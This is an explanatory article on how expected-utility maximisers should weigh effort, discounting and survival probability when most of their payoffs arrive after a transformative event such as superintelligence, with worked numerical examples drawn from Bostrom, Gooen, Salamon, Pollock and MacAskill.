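# How expected value maximisers should act when their payoffs arrive only after a transformative event

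## What is the decision problem?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. In this problem, the agent expects a single large change, and expects most or all of what it values to come after that change. Suppose a 40-year-old woman thinks that within about twenty years something will happen after which her income, her health and perhaps the length of her life will bear little relation to what they are now. She has a few spare hours each week and some spare money each year. How should she divide them between enjoying life now, her health, work that might make the change turn out better, and savings?

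A *transformative event*, or "the event" for short, is a single change after which an agent's circumstances, and what its efforts can bring it, are very different. Emigration or a revolution can be one. Treating the event as a single change is a simplification. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) grants that very advanced AI may arrive through a long series of small steps, with no one moment of launch. Bostrom models it as one moment anyway because that makes the structure of the choice easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to carry over to messier cases.

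### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *How much should we value life?*, a 2021 online essay, applies this to the length of a life. A 10% chance of living 100,000 years is worth 10,000 years in expectation, though the person has a 90% chance of not living that long.

Years and money are poor measures of what an agent cares about, however. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for both men. They differ because of *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each further unit of money or life adds less value than the one before. In Bostrom's example, most people would value ten extra years more if added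 to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390.

Expected utility therefore puts utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, in the place of ducats or years:

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

The expected utility of an act a is found by multiplying the utility of each outcome o by its probability if the agent does a, then adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the utilities were instead 8, 4 and 2, her order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would win by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between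 outcomes as well as their order, so the woman of 40 has to know how much she prefers life after the event to life before it.

The best-known argument for this rule is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains for non-specialists. The theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings never run in a circle. It also assumes that, when choosing between two options, the agent ignores any circumstance in which both lead to the same result, and that no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gain that carried even the tiniest chance of it. If these conditions hold, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. People accept a tiny chance of death whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10, so the last condition is less extreme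 than it sounds. The essay defends that condition with confidence only for choices that fall short of steering the entire future of humanity.

Other philosophers reject the rule or want to amend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot easily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least two of these bear on the woman's problem, since her gain may be enormous and its probability is hard to estimate. The agent discussed here maximises expected utility by assumption, and "value" from now on means value in units of utility.

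### The model

Cut the agent's future at the event. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = u(a) + s(a) × V(a)

The first part, u(a), is what the action brings the agent before the event: the holidays and good dinners, less the effort and the expense, with allowance for the chance that an early death cuts them short. V(a) is the *post-event payoff*, the value to the agent of what happens after the event, given that the agent is there to receive it. And s(a) is the *survival probability*, the chance that the agent is alive and able to collect after the event. (Someone who comes through the event in a permanent coma is alive and collects nothing.)

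All three depend on a, because an action can affect any of them. A week in the mountains raises u. A blood-pressure check lowers u slightly and raises s. Saving money lowers u and may raise V. Trying to influence how the event turns out may raise V, and also s if the event could kill her.

A fuller formula would have a third term, (1 − s) times the utility of being dead. We can remove it by setting that utility at zero, because a utility scale has no natural zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding the same number to every outcome never changes which act comes out best. Adding it to only some outcomes can. Suppose action A gives s = 0.9 and V = 10, action B gives s = 0.8 and V = 12, and u is the same for both. B wins, 9.6 to 9. If we add 20 to V in both cases but leave death at zero, A wins, 27 to 25.6, because the agent's preferences have changed. She now thinks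 being alive after the event is far better than being dead, so she cares more about getting there. A negative V would mean that life after the event is worse than being dead.

As it stands, the formula applies to a *self-regarding payoff*, one that counts for the agent only if the agent is alive to enjoy it, such as a longer life. An *impartial payoff* counts for the agent whether or not the agent lives to see it, as when a mother wants the world to be safe for her children after her death. Expected utility theory allows both, since it does not require preferences to be selfish, but people who write about AI have given much more attention to impartial payoffs. The forum post *Prudential implications of the most important century* is addressed to effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. It reports seeing plenty of discussion there of what the coming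 of AI means for doing good, but none of what it means for a person's own interests.

A *survival discount* multiplies a later payoff by the chance of being alive to receive it. It differs from *pure time preference*, which is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Someone has pure time preference if they prefer a week's holiday this summer to the same week next summer, even though they are certain to be alive and no better off next summer. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" only for the preference for utility now over utility later.

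Economists described the survival motive long before they formalised it. John Rae wrote in 1834 that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, while sailors and soldiers spend recklessly. A century later, Paul Samuelson's standard model combined all such motives into one discount rate, which is convenient but doesn't show how much of a person's impatience comes from the risk of death. Here V, which the agent values from today's standpoint, includes any pure time preference, and s accounts for the risk of death. Bostrom also separates the two, because an agent who included mortality in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

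A survival probability over many years depends on the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, use a death rate of 0.13% a year, the American figure for people aged 30 to 31 in 2019. At that constant rate, a person has a 97% chance of living another twenty years and a 27% chance of living another thousand. The woman of 40 faces a higher rate, which climbs as she ages. If the event has a hazard rate of 5% a year, the average wait is twenty years, and there is a 36% chance that it has not happened by then.

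### All the payoffs, most of them, or only the largest

People who say that what they care about lies after the event may mean that all their payoffs come after it, or only that most do. For a revolutionary to whom nothing before the revolution matters, u(a) is the same whatever he does, so he can simply maximise s × V. If someone has most, but not all, of her payoffs after the event, u still varies with what she does, and she has to count anything she sacrifices now as a loss.

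A still weaker condition is that the largest individual payoffs come after the event. Suppose an emigrant's new life would be worth 100 to him, more than any other single good he can expect, and he has a 60% chance of reaching it. It then contributes 60 to the expected value of his plan. If the friendships and ordinary pleasures of the years before he leaves add up to 70, most of the plan's expected value comes before departure, even though the best thing in it comes after.

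Gustafsson and Kosonen draw a related distinction for very long lives, using a date a hundred years away instead of an event. On their weak thesis, a person's acts affect her expected well-being *mostly* through the far future. On their strong thesis, they do so *overwhelmingly*, and she can often ignore short-term effects altogether. For the strong thesis, they require 10,000 times as many expected years of life after the first century as within it, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A guaranteed end to ageing would fall far short of this. With a 0.13% annual risk of death, life expectancy would be about 770 years and the ratio would be below 8. Most of a person's expected years would then come after the first century, but the years within it would still be too large a share to ignore.

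The next hour or dollar can do more good before the event even when most of the expected value lies after it. The *marginal payoff* of an action is the change in payoff from one more unit of effort or money. Suppose the woman of 40 starts with u = 20, s = 0.75 and V = 100, so that 75 of her 95 expected units come after the event. Spending $2,000 on a holiday would add 3 to u, while saving it would add 2 to V, which is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The holiday is therefore the better choice. With other numbers saving would be better, so she has to compare the marginal payoffs rather than the totals.

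### Dying before the event and dying because of it

An agent can miss the post-event payoff by dying first, of a heart attack or in a car, while the event goes ahead without her. Or she can live to see the event and the event can kill her. Write r for the chance that the event comes while she is alive, and c for the chance that the event, when it comes, brings a catastrophe that she does not survive. Leaving aside survivors who cannot collect,

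s = r × (1 − c)

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.2, s is 0.72. The possibility that the event doesn't come in her lifetime lowers r, and in that case u covers her whole life.

Exercise and seat belts raise r but don't affect c. If she dies early, what she wanted for her children can still happen, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would prevent that too. Each year of delay makes her more likely to die before the event, which lowers r, but it may also lower c if somebody uses the year to make the event safer.

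Risky surgery has this structure without involving AI. Bostrom describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, he can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. The operation is the event, the months of waiting reduce r, the risk of dying in surgery is c, and the healthy years afterwards are V. If a more skilful surgeon might become available later, waiting could lower c, but it would also lower r.

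The usual case in writing on this problem is the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than people at practically every intellectual task, partly because its possible outcomes vary so widely. Growiec and Prettner (2025) write about transformative AI, which would eventually outperform humans in all economically valuable tasks and fully automate labour. Their scenarios range from human extinction to unprecedented growth and abundance, so both c and V could be very large. Bostrom supposes that medicine after a successful transition could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years otherwise. If this assumption about future medicine is right, V could be far larger than any benefit from surgery.

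The other reason is timing. If the event were certain to come next week, or certain not to come for three centuries, r would hardly matter. Writers on AI mostly place it somewhere in between. *How much should we value life?* started from a 50% chance that a 30-year-old would live to see superintelligence and raised it to 70% after allowing for longer lifespans, but warned that the arithmetic was rough. Those figures rest on expert surveys from 2017 and earlier. The *Singularity Survival Guide*, a forum post on avoiding accidents and other preventable deaths, allows only 5 to 20 years before the event.

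Unlike a patient who can refuse or postpone an operation, the woman of 40 has almost no say in when superintelligence arrives, and most of her choices are about how to live in the meantime. (Bostrom's model looks for the best launch date from the standpoint of the world's present population as a whole.) Should she spend her next spare hour on payoffs after the event just because more of the value lies there? Should she scale down later payoffs by her own chance of dying, or does that chance cancel out when she compares one action with another? How much money or pleasure should she be willing to give up for an extra percentage point of s? Will her savings and influence still be worth anything afterwards? If she could help to bring the event forward, how large a c should she accept? And how do the answers change if she cannot put a number on s, or if the person who receives V wants different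 things from the person who worked for it?

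## Why would an agent put its effort into payoffs after the event?

Someone who expects most of what she values to come after the event may conclude that most of her effort should go there too. Set out in steps, her reasoning is this:

1. The payoffs after the event are far larger than the payoffs before it.
2. What she does now can change the later payoffs.
3. Her chance of being there to collect them is not tiny.
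4. Value adds up across time, so a gain after the event can make up for a loss before it.
5. So she should put her effort into the later payoffs.

Even if all the earlier steps are true, the last step follows only with the further premise that one more unit of effort brings a larger expected gain after the event than before it.

### What the next hour is worth

The woman of 40, who earlier compared a holiday with savings, can do better by putting effort into the present even when nearly all her expected utility lies after the event. Suppose she values life before the event at u = 10 and life after it at V = 1,000, with s = 0.3. Her expected utility is 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 310, and 97% of it lies after the event. Spending a spare hour on the later payoff would raise V by 1 and her expected utility by 0.3. Spending it at dinner with a friend would raise u by 0.5, so she should go to dinner. The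 1,000 doesn't affect the choice, because she has the same 30% chance of it either way.

Even if most of an agent's value lies after the event, its next hour of effort may be worth more elsewhere. Overlooking this is probably the most common mistake people make about the problem.

The size of V matters if the hour changes her chance of collecting it. An hour that raised s from 0.3 to 0.301 would be worth 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, twice as much as the dinner. It also matters if effort raises a payoff by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, since 1% of 1,000 is 10 while 1% of 10 is 0.1. Savings might work like this if ownership survives the event. So a large V can be a reason to look for such actions, but she still has to find one.

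An agent may have reason to put some of her time into a later payoff without putting in all of it. Suppose her first hour with friends each week adds 0.5 and each further hour adds 0.05 less than the one before, while every hour of work on the later payoff is worth 0.3. She should spend four hours with her friends, can spend the fifth either way, and should work for the rest. She should give all her time to the later payoff only if an hour's work is worth more than 0.5, the value of her first hour with friends.

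### How much can one person change?

One person's influence on something as large as the arrival of superintelligence is likely to be very small. Suppose 1,000 people can together raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20%. On average, each of them adds 0.0001 to the probability. If one of them gives up one unit of ordinary happiness to do the work, V has to exceed 10,000 for her to gain from it. She also benefits from what the other 999 do even if she does nothing, so a selfish person has good reason to leave the work to them.

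An agent with an impartial payoff counts everyone's gains, including her own. If 8 billion people each stand to gain 1,000 units from the good outcome, a 0.0001 increase in its probability is worth 0.1 units to her alone and 800 million units to everyone combined. Much of the disagreement about whether to work on such events arises because some people count only their own gains and others count everyone's.

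Ozzie Gooen's *Critique My Model: The EV of AGI to Selfish Individuals* estimates the expected value to a selfish person of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Gooen measures value in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one and death counts as zero. The model covers only futures in which a single AGI comes to dominate the world, and doesn't compare them with futures without AGI. Gooen estimates that in those futures a given person has roughly a 99.7% chance of dying, a 0.25% chance of living indefinitely in a good state and a 0.16% chance of living indefinitely in a bad one. The good outcome is so unlikely because it requires the AGI to preserve humans, the person to live long enough to see it, and whoever controls the AGI to choose to keep that particular person alive.

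Even so, the expected value came out at 420 QALYs, with a 90% interval from about −300 to 1,600. Gooen took 50 QALYs as a rough figure for what a person could otherwise expect, so most of a selfish person's expected value would come after AGI. He found this useful for calming his own impulses, since a chocolate bar matters little if there is so much more to come. But giving it up gains him nothing unless it makes him more likely to reach that future, or better off when he does. He also distinguished total from marginal value. If a good outcome is worth 1,000 QALYs to a selfish person, a year of hard work towards it is worth much less. He thought that selfish people who know about the risk might do best not to worry about it.

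One reader then objected that Gooen's model treated time discounting as certain, when most people don't endorse pure time preference. Gooen agreed. He allowed at least a 1% chance that a rational selfish agent would, on reflection, accept a discount rate of 10⁻¹³ or lower, and the total rose from 420 QALYs to 100 million. He also found that the universe might remain usable for 10²⁵⁰⁰ years, not the 6 billion he had assumed. Another reader thought the model gave humanity about a 66% chance of coming through safely, but Gooen explained that nearly all the probability was on everyone dying. He added a note at the top warning that the comments had made the model somewhat outdated.

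The change in the total also undermines his conclusion about work. Suppose a selfish person loses half a QALY of enjoyment by working hard for a year. If her total is 420 QALYs, the work has to raise it by 0.12% to be worthwhile, so she would have to be one of fewer than 840 equal contributors who together doubled it. If her total is 100 million, an increase of five parts in a billion is enough. Whether she should do the work therefore depends on a 1% guess about how she would feel about the very distant future, which is a good reason not to rely on either answer.

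### Do the two sides compete for effort?

So far, each hour has gone either to the present or to the later payoff. Commenters argued over whether the two come apart so neatly beneath Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), a LessWrong post about how to live if AI may soon transform the world. A commenter who writes as "cat from /dev/null" proposed this formula:

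U = a·Ua + b·Ub

Ua is the utility of things after superintelligence, and Ub is the utility of things before it. The commenter scaled both to a similar size so that the weights a and b measure how much the person cares about each. The formula has the same form as u + s × V, although survival doesn't appear in it separately.

The commenter accepted Salamon's point that much of what looks like effort for Ub also helps Ua, because people who look after themselves and keep learning usually contribute more in the long run, but doubted that work on Ua does much for Ub. A top American college costs about $50,000 a year more than a state school, or $200,000 over four years, and for a suitable child it might be at least 10% better. Many people would gladly pay $200,000 to cut the existential risk from AI by 10%, but nobody can buy that reduction at that price. The commenter thought that paying the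 fees would serve Ub better than spending the money on AI risk, even if these numbers were off by a factor of about 100.

Rob Bensinger replied that parents want their children to have long, happy lives, and that protecting them from AI is part of the same goal, just as protecting them from car accidents is. Zack M. Davis objected that life after AGI really will be a different world, and that Bensinger's earlier college example was about delaying the change long enough for the children to reach college. Bensinger granted that college would probably disappear or change beyond recognition, but said he was objecting to people who reason as if nothing they want now could be at stake in the event.

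Bensinger is right that a goal stays the same whether its payoff comes before or after the event. A mother who wants her daughter to be alive and happy at 50 wants the same thing whether the event comes when the daughter is 10 or 60. But the doubt he was answering was about the impact of each unit of effort. His main reply, that nearly all the variation in how long and how happily children will live depends on how the transition goes, is again a claim about the total. If $200,000 lowered the risk by one in a million, a parent who cared only about her own child would do better to spend the money on college fees. Someone who cared equally about all 8 billion people would count the same reduction as 8,000 lives saved in expectation, and would choose it over college for the child.

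### Can a later gain make up for a present loss?

Adding up value across time is harmless as a method of accounting. But an agent makes a mistake if it sacrifices the present for later payoffs and forgets that the person making those sacrifices also has to do the later work.

Another commenter, Buck, tentatively suggested that a good deal of burnout might be optimal for reducing AI risk. Some people would be worth hiring if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they worked 35, so perhaps they should try it, and leave the field for good if they can't keep it up. Salamon agreed that this could make sense if only one engineering project mattered and each person's work would count for only a year or two, but she didn't think this was the situation. Newcomers can expect to be more productive in two years than they are now, and the work needs people alert enough to notice when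 a project has stopped making sense. In 2009, she had told herself that she could cut corners because she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, before her part in the effort became negligible. Thirteen years later, she still didn't think it was. An agent who exhausts herself for an event that then comes late has lost some of u and is less able to improve V.

Salamon also described a harder case. In about 2016 she wanted a child, but she expected superintelligence soon and thought her work on safety mattered, so she decided to wait and hope for a child afterwards. She thought it over carefully, and most of the people she consulted found the decision sound. She says she then fell into a kind of bleached-out depression in which she found it hard to care about anything, and she traced it partly to that decision. We can't infer from one person's account how often this happens. But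 if she had counted the delay only as some lost years of parenthood, to be more than made up for later, her calculation would have left out its effect on the rest of her life and on the work for which she was waiting.

Bensinger wondered in reply whether, for some part of a person, no later gain can make up for missing the chance to have children before 45. An expected value maximiser can allow for that by counting the full loss, which may be very large, in u. But she can't assume that every present good will still be available after the event.

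### How large can the later payoff be?

The premise that later payoffs are far larger looks safest when the payoff is a very long life. With Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years of life expectancy against 40, the later life is 35 times as long. But utility needn't keep pace with years. Suppose the utility of living L more years is

U(L) = 100 × L / (L + 60)

Forty more years are then worth 40, and 1,400 more years are worth 96, which is 2.4 times as much. A billion years are worth just under 100. This utility function is *bounded*, meaning that no outcome can be worth more than a fixed limit.

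Suppose a button kills whoever presses it with 60% probability, takes them to a utopia lasting billions of years with 15% probability, and does nothing the remaining 25% of the time. Someone who maximises expected years should press it. For an expected utility maximiser, if death is worth 0, the rest of an ordinary life is worth 1 and utopia is worth V, then pressing is worth 0.25 + 0.15 × V. This is more than 1 only if V is more than 5. On the bounded function above, utopia is worth at most 2.5 ordinary lives of 40 years, so she should not press the button.

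Diminishing marginal utility alone is not enough to produce this result. If her utility were the square root of her remaining years, a billion years would still be worth 5,000 times as much as 40, and she should press the button. Her utility must have a fairly low ceiling for her to be right to refuse.

Many people would be frightened to press it even if they believed the odds. Their fear may be stopping them from doing something they would endorse on reflection. Or they may not value a billion years at more than five times an ordinary life, in which case they are maximising expected utility. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an agent's utilities come from her preferences between gambles, so V is enormous only if she is willing to gamble on it, and she can't establish its size first and then conclude that she ought to gamble.

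Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that a rational agent's utility needn't have a ceiling. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any chance above zero, however small, of living longer, provided the chance was of enough extra years. His preferences seem coherent, and only an unbounded utility function can represent them. The usual reason for insisting on a ceiling is that an agent without one can fall into traps. In one of their puzzles, a gambler who values each dollar equally is offered an endless list of bets on how many tosses a coin takes to land tails. The first bet pays $3 if it takes one toss. The second costs $4 if it takes one toss but pays $9 if it takes two, the third costs $10 if it takes two, and so on. Every bet has a positive expected value, but a gambler who takes them all loses exactly $1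 whatever the coin does. They reply that when there are infinitely many bets, a rational agent need not take every bet that looks good on its own.

Without a ceiling, a big enough V can outweigh any s, however small. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them she has about two chances in 10²² of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and is otherwise certain to die at once. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices is reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unwelcome. A reckless theory requires giving up a sure good of any size for a tiny chance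 of something vast enough. A timid theory permits passing up any gain, however great, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Unbounded expected utility is reckless and bounded expected utility is timid. An agent with s = 0.3 can mostly ignore the dilemma. Gooen's revised total is more exposed to it, because most of the 100 million QALYs depend on about one chance in 40,000, which combines a 1% chance that the agent hardly discounts the future with a 0.25% chance of a good outcome.

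### Can the agent postpone enjoyment for ever?

An agent who always prefers a larger payoff later may never enjoy anything, because there is always more future to secure. Suppose she gives up present pleasures to work towards a galactic civilisation, and the event goes well. If that sacrifice was rational, it may seem just as rational, once the civilisation exists, to spend its resources on delaying the heat death of the universe.

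Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a simpler version of the puzzle, which the philosopher John Pollock posed in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever", so whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it today.

In a harsher example from Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two further days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts again. He would gain by accepting any finite number of these offers, but he accepts one every evening and so spends eternity in Hell. He goes wrong because he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

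So she should choose a whole plan for the bottle instead of asking each day whether to wait another. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock came to favour this approach for decisions in general. His example is an agent who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. The best single trip may be to load both and risk breaking the springs, but two trips may be better, and an agent that compares only single actions will miss that option. Pollock also argued that outside toy problems there is often no best plan, because someone can usually construct a better one. This is true of the wine, since the plan to drink it in 20 years is worse than the plan to drink it in 21.

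Sometimes an agent has no best plan, because every plan can be improved on. Arntzenius and colleagues consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If her utility has an upper limit, she can come close to it by picking a very large number. If it has none, we can say only that two years is a better choice than one, three is better than two, and so on. In either case she has to choose a stopping point and keep to it. When the chosen day arrives, waiting one more day will look better again, so it helps if she can bind herself. Someone deciding when to drink a wine that keeps improving, for instance, could invite guests to share it on a set day. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that someone who comes to ruin only because she can't bind herself has not been irrational. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) rejects the related claim that such disasters don't count against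 the decision rule that led to them.

An ordinary risk of loss is often enough to make her drink the wine eventually. Suppose the wine is worth 10 now and gains 1 each year, and the bottle has a 2% chance of breaking each year. After 39 years the wine is worth 49. Waiting another year would make it worth 50, but 0.98 × 50 is 49, so she gains nothing by waiting. If its value instead grows by 5% a year, each year of waiting multiplies its expected value by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. She then always does better to wait, even though the bottle is certain to break eventually if she always does.

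A single event with a known date avoids the puzzle as long as nothing better comes after it. If the wine is worth 10 until 1 January 2046 and 1,000 from then on, she should drink it on that day. If the event instead has a 5% chance of coming each year, the choice is harder because she may die before it comes, but she still doesn't face an endless series of better offers. The puzzle returns if the payoff can keep growing after the event, or if she expects a greater one later. Someone who plans to live for thousands of years on invested wealth could be in that position. She could wait for superintelligence, find that her fortune now doubles every year, and put off spending it for the same reason as before. To avoid this, she has to decide what she is saving for and how much would be enough.

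## Should the agent discount for its own chance of dying?

The formula EU(a) = u(a) + s(a) × V(a) scales down the payoff V(a) by s(a), the agent's chance of living to collect it. This seems right, but it often makes no difference to the choice, because the agent is comparing options, and s may be the same for all of them.

### When survival cancels out

Suppose an emigrant has one free month before he sails. He can learn the language of his new country, which will be worth 30 to him if he arrives, or a trade, which will be worth 20. The two are equally tiring, and neither makes him more likely to arrive. If his chance of arriving is 0.9, the language is worth 27 in expectation and the trade 18. If his chance is 0.1, they are worth 3 and 2, so he should learn the language in either case.

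For any two options a and b with the same u and the same s,

EU(a) − EU(b) = s × [V(a) − V(b)]

As long as s is above zero, the better option is the one with the higher V. The emigrant can plan as though he were sure to arrive, and he doesn't need to know his chances.

Two conditions apply. V assumes that he arrives, so he has to judge the language and the trade by the circumstances in which he arrives. This takes more care when s is unknown and varies between possible worlds. Both payoffs must also depend on his surviving to the same point. If the language is useful at once but the trade only after ten years, the chance that he dies during those ten years counts against the trade and belongs in V.

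### When some payoffs come before the event

The emigrant could instead spend the month with the friends he is leaving behind, which would be worth 6 to him now. If his chance of arriving is 0.9, he should still learn the language, because its expected value is 27. If his chance is 0.1, that value falls to 3, and he should see his friends. The two options are equally good at s = 0.2, because 0.2 × 30 = 6.

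If the agent has probability s of surviving the event, one unit of value after the event is worth s units before it. The agent should therefore give up a unit now only for more than 1/s units later. That threshold is about 1.33 units at s = 0.75, 3.33 at s = 0.3, and 20 at s = 0.05.

With diminishing marginal utility, a lower s usually shifts the balance towards the present without emptying the later side. Suppose the woman of 40 has $9,000 to divide between spending now and spending after the event, and her utility from each part is the natural logarithm of the amount. She does best when the last dollar adds as much expected utility on one side as on the other:

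1/x = s/y

where x is what she spends now and y is what she keeps. If she is certain to survive, she should keep half. At s = 0.5 she should keep $3,000, and at s = 0.2 only $1,500. Under this utility function the split stays the same even if every dollar she keeps turns into ten, because multiplying her savings by ten adds the same amount to her utility however much she saved. The later payoff can grow a great deal without giving her a reason to save more.

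### When the choice changes s

Some options change the agent's chance of survival. If these options have the same u, the agent should choose the one with the highest s × V. Multiplying s by 1.1 then does as much good as multiplying V by 1.1.

The 10% here is a proportion of s, so a 10% rise takes s from 0.2 to 0.22, or from 0.9 to 0.99. One extra percentage point of survival is worth as much as a 5% rise in V to someone with a 20% chance of surviving, but only as much as a 1.1% rise to someone with a 90% chance. Someone with a 90% chance can raise it by at most about 11%, while V may be able to rise by much more.

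Now suppose a revolutionary is sure the revolution will succeed but unsure whether he will survive it. He cares only about what happens afterwards. Under plan A he stays in the background, where his chance of survival s is 0.20 and the payoff V is 100. Under plan B he takes a prominent post, which raises V to 110 but lowers s to 0.18. If he cares only about what he himself will enjoy, plan A is worth 0.20 × 100 = 20 and plan B is worth 0.18 × 110 = 19.8, so he should choose A. The 10% gain in V doesn't quite make up for the 10% loss in s, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

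### Payoffs that don't need the agent alive

Change what the revolutionary wants. Under each plan, 60 units of the value now come from his country's freedom, which will arrive whether or not he is there to see it. Write D for the value that accrues when the agent is dead. The expected value of a plan is then

s × V + (1 − s) × D

Plan A is worth 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 60 = 68. Plan B is worth 0.18 × 110 + 0.82 × 60 = 69, so he should choose B.

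The same formula can be written as D + s × (V − D). Either plan is worth 60 to him even if he dies. Living through the revolution adds 40 under plan A and 50 under plan B, and only this extra value is multiplied by s, his chance of surviving. The two plans tie when D is 10, so he doesn't have to be very unselfish for the answer to change. If everything he wanted would happen without him, V and D would be equal, s would drop out of the formula, and B would win by 110 to 100.

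A self-regarding agent should discount later payoffs by its full chance of dying, while an impartial agent should discount only for the influence it would lose by dying, which depends on its plans. Someone who gives money today to make the event safer needn't discount the benefit for her own later death, because her death wouldn't undo it. If she plans instead to save the money and give it away after the event, she should discount for the chance that she dies first, unless her will would make the gift for her. A scientist halfway through developing a vaccine that only she can finish should apply nearly the full discount even if she is impartial, because her death would prevent nearly all the good she is working for.

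However, an impartial agent can't ignore every kind of death. In the earlier example, the woman of 40 has a 0.9 chance of living to see the event, which has a 0.2 chance of bringing a catastrophe. She should multiply the value of her own later pleasures by 0.72, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, she should multiply the value of her hopes for humanity by 0.8. She should multiply the value of her daughter's happiness by her daughter's chance of surviving. Most people have payoffs of all these kinds, so they should discount each one by the survival probability it depends on.

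### Why death has to count as zero

A 10% rise in s is worth the same as a 10% rise in V only if the agent values death at zero. If death has a value D of 60 and V is 100, a 10% rise in s is worth 10% of V − D, which is 4 units, or 4% of V. If D is −100 instead, the same rise in s is worth 20 units, or 20% of V. An agent's claim that it would "give up a tenth of V for a tenth more survival" therefore has no definite meaning until the agent fixes the value of death.

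When death has the same value under every option, we can restore the product rule by again resetting the zero of the scale. In the revolutionary's case, this makes death worth 0 and survival worth 40 under plan A and 50 under plan B. The products are 8 and 9, so B is better by one unit, the same margin as 69 to 68 on the original scale. He would be wrong to set death at zero while leaving V at 100 and 110, because that would count his country's freedom as something he loses by dying.

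Subtracting a single number doesn't work if death has a different value under each option. If plan B also included a book that would help his country after his death, so that D was 60 under A and 65 under B, he would have to use the full formula. A parent deciding whether to buy life insurance would also need it, since the policy changes what happens after her death but not her chance of dying.

### The same rule for a civilisation

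In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) applies the product rule to humanity's long-term future and writes its expected value as roughly S × F. S (Surviving) is the probability that civilisation avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

As an illustration close to his own views, MacAskill suggests an 80% chance of survival (S) and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one given survival (F). Removing all the risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. This is because any agent with a good chance of survival has little room to raise S, which in this case can rise by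 at most a quarter, while F can rise tenfold.

These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much an hour of work would achieve. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving F as the strongest objection to his case, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority.

Civilisation also has its own version of D, the value of the future if civilisation fails. S × F is right only if that value is about zero. MacAskill thinks that if only humans died out, it is more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If their civilisations would be valuable too, some value remains after human extinction, and preventing extinction is worth less than it first appears, just as the 60 units weakened the revolutionary's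 reasons for staying alive.

Multiplying by an average V can also overstate the value of raising the chance of survival, because the futures that would otherwise have ended early may be worse than average. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the world is almost certainly badly run, and the future she saves has an expected F of only 1.9%. Similarly, a patient who survives because of a desperate operation may have worse health than the average survivor. The agent should then value the extra chance of survival by the expected value of the life it would add.

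*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two parts of an action's effect with a formula that works for a person as well as a civilisation. In the notation used here, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the gain from replacing option a with option b as

[s(b) − s(a)] × V(a) + s(b) × [V(b) − V(a)]

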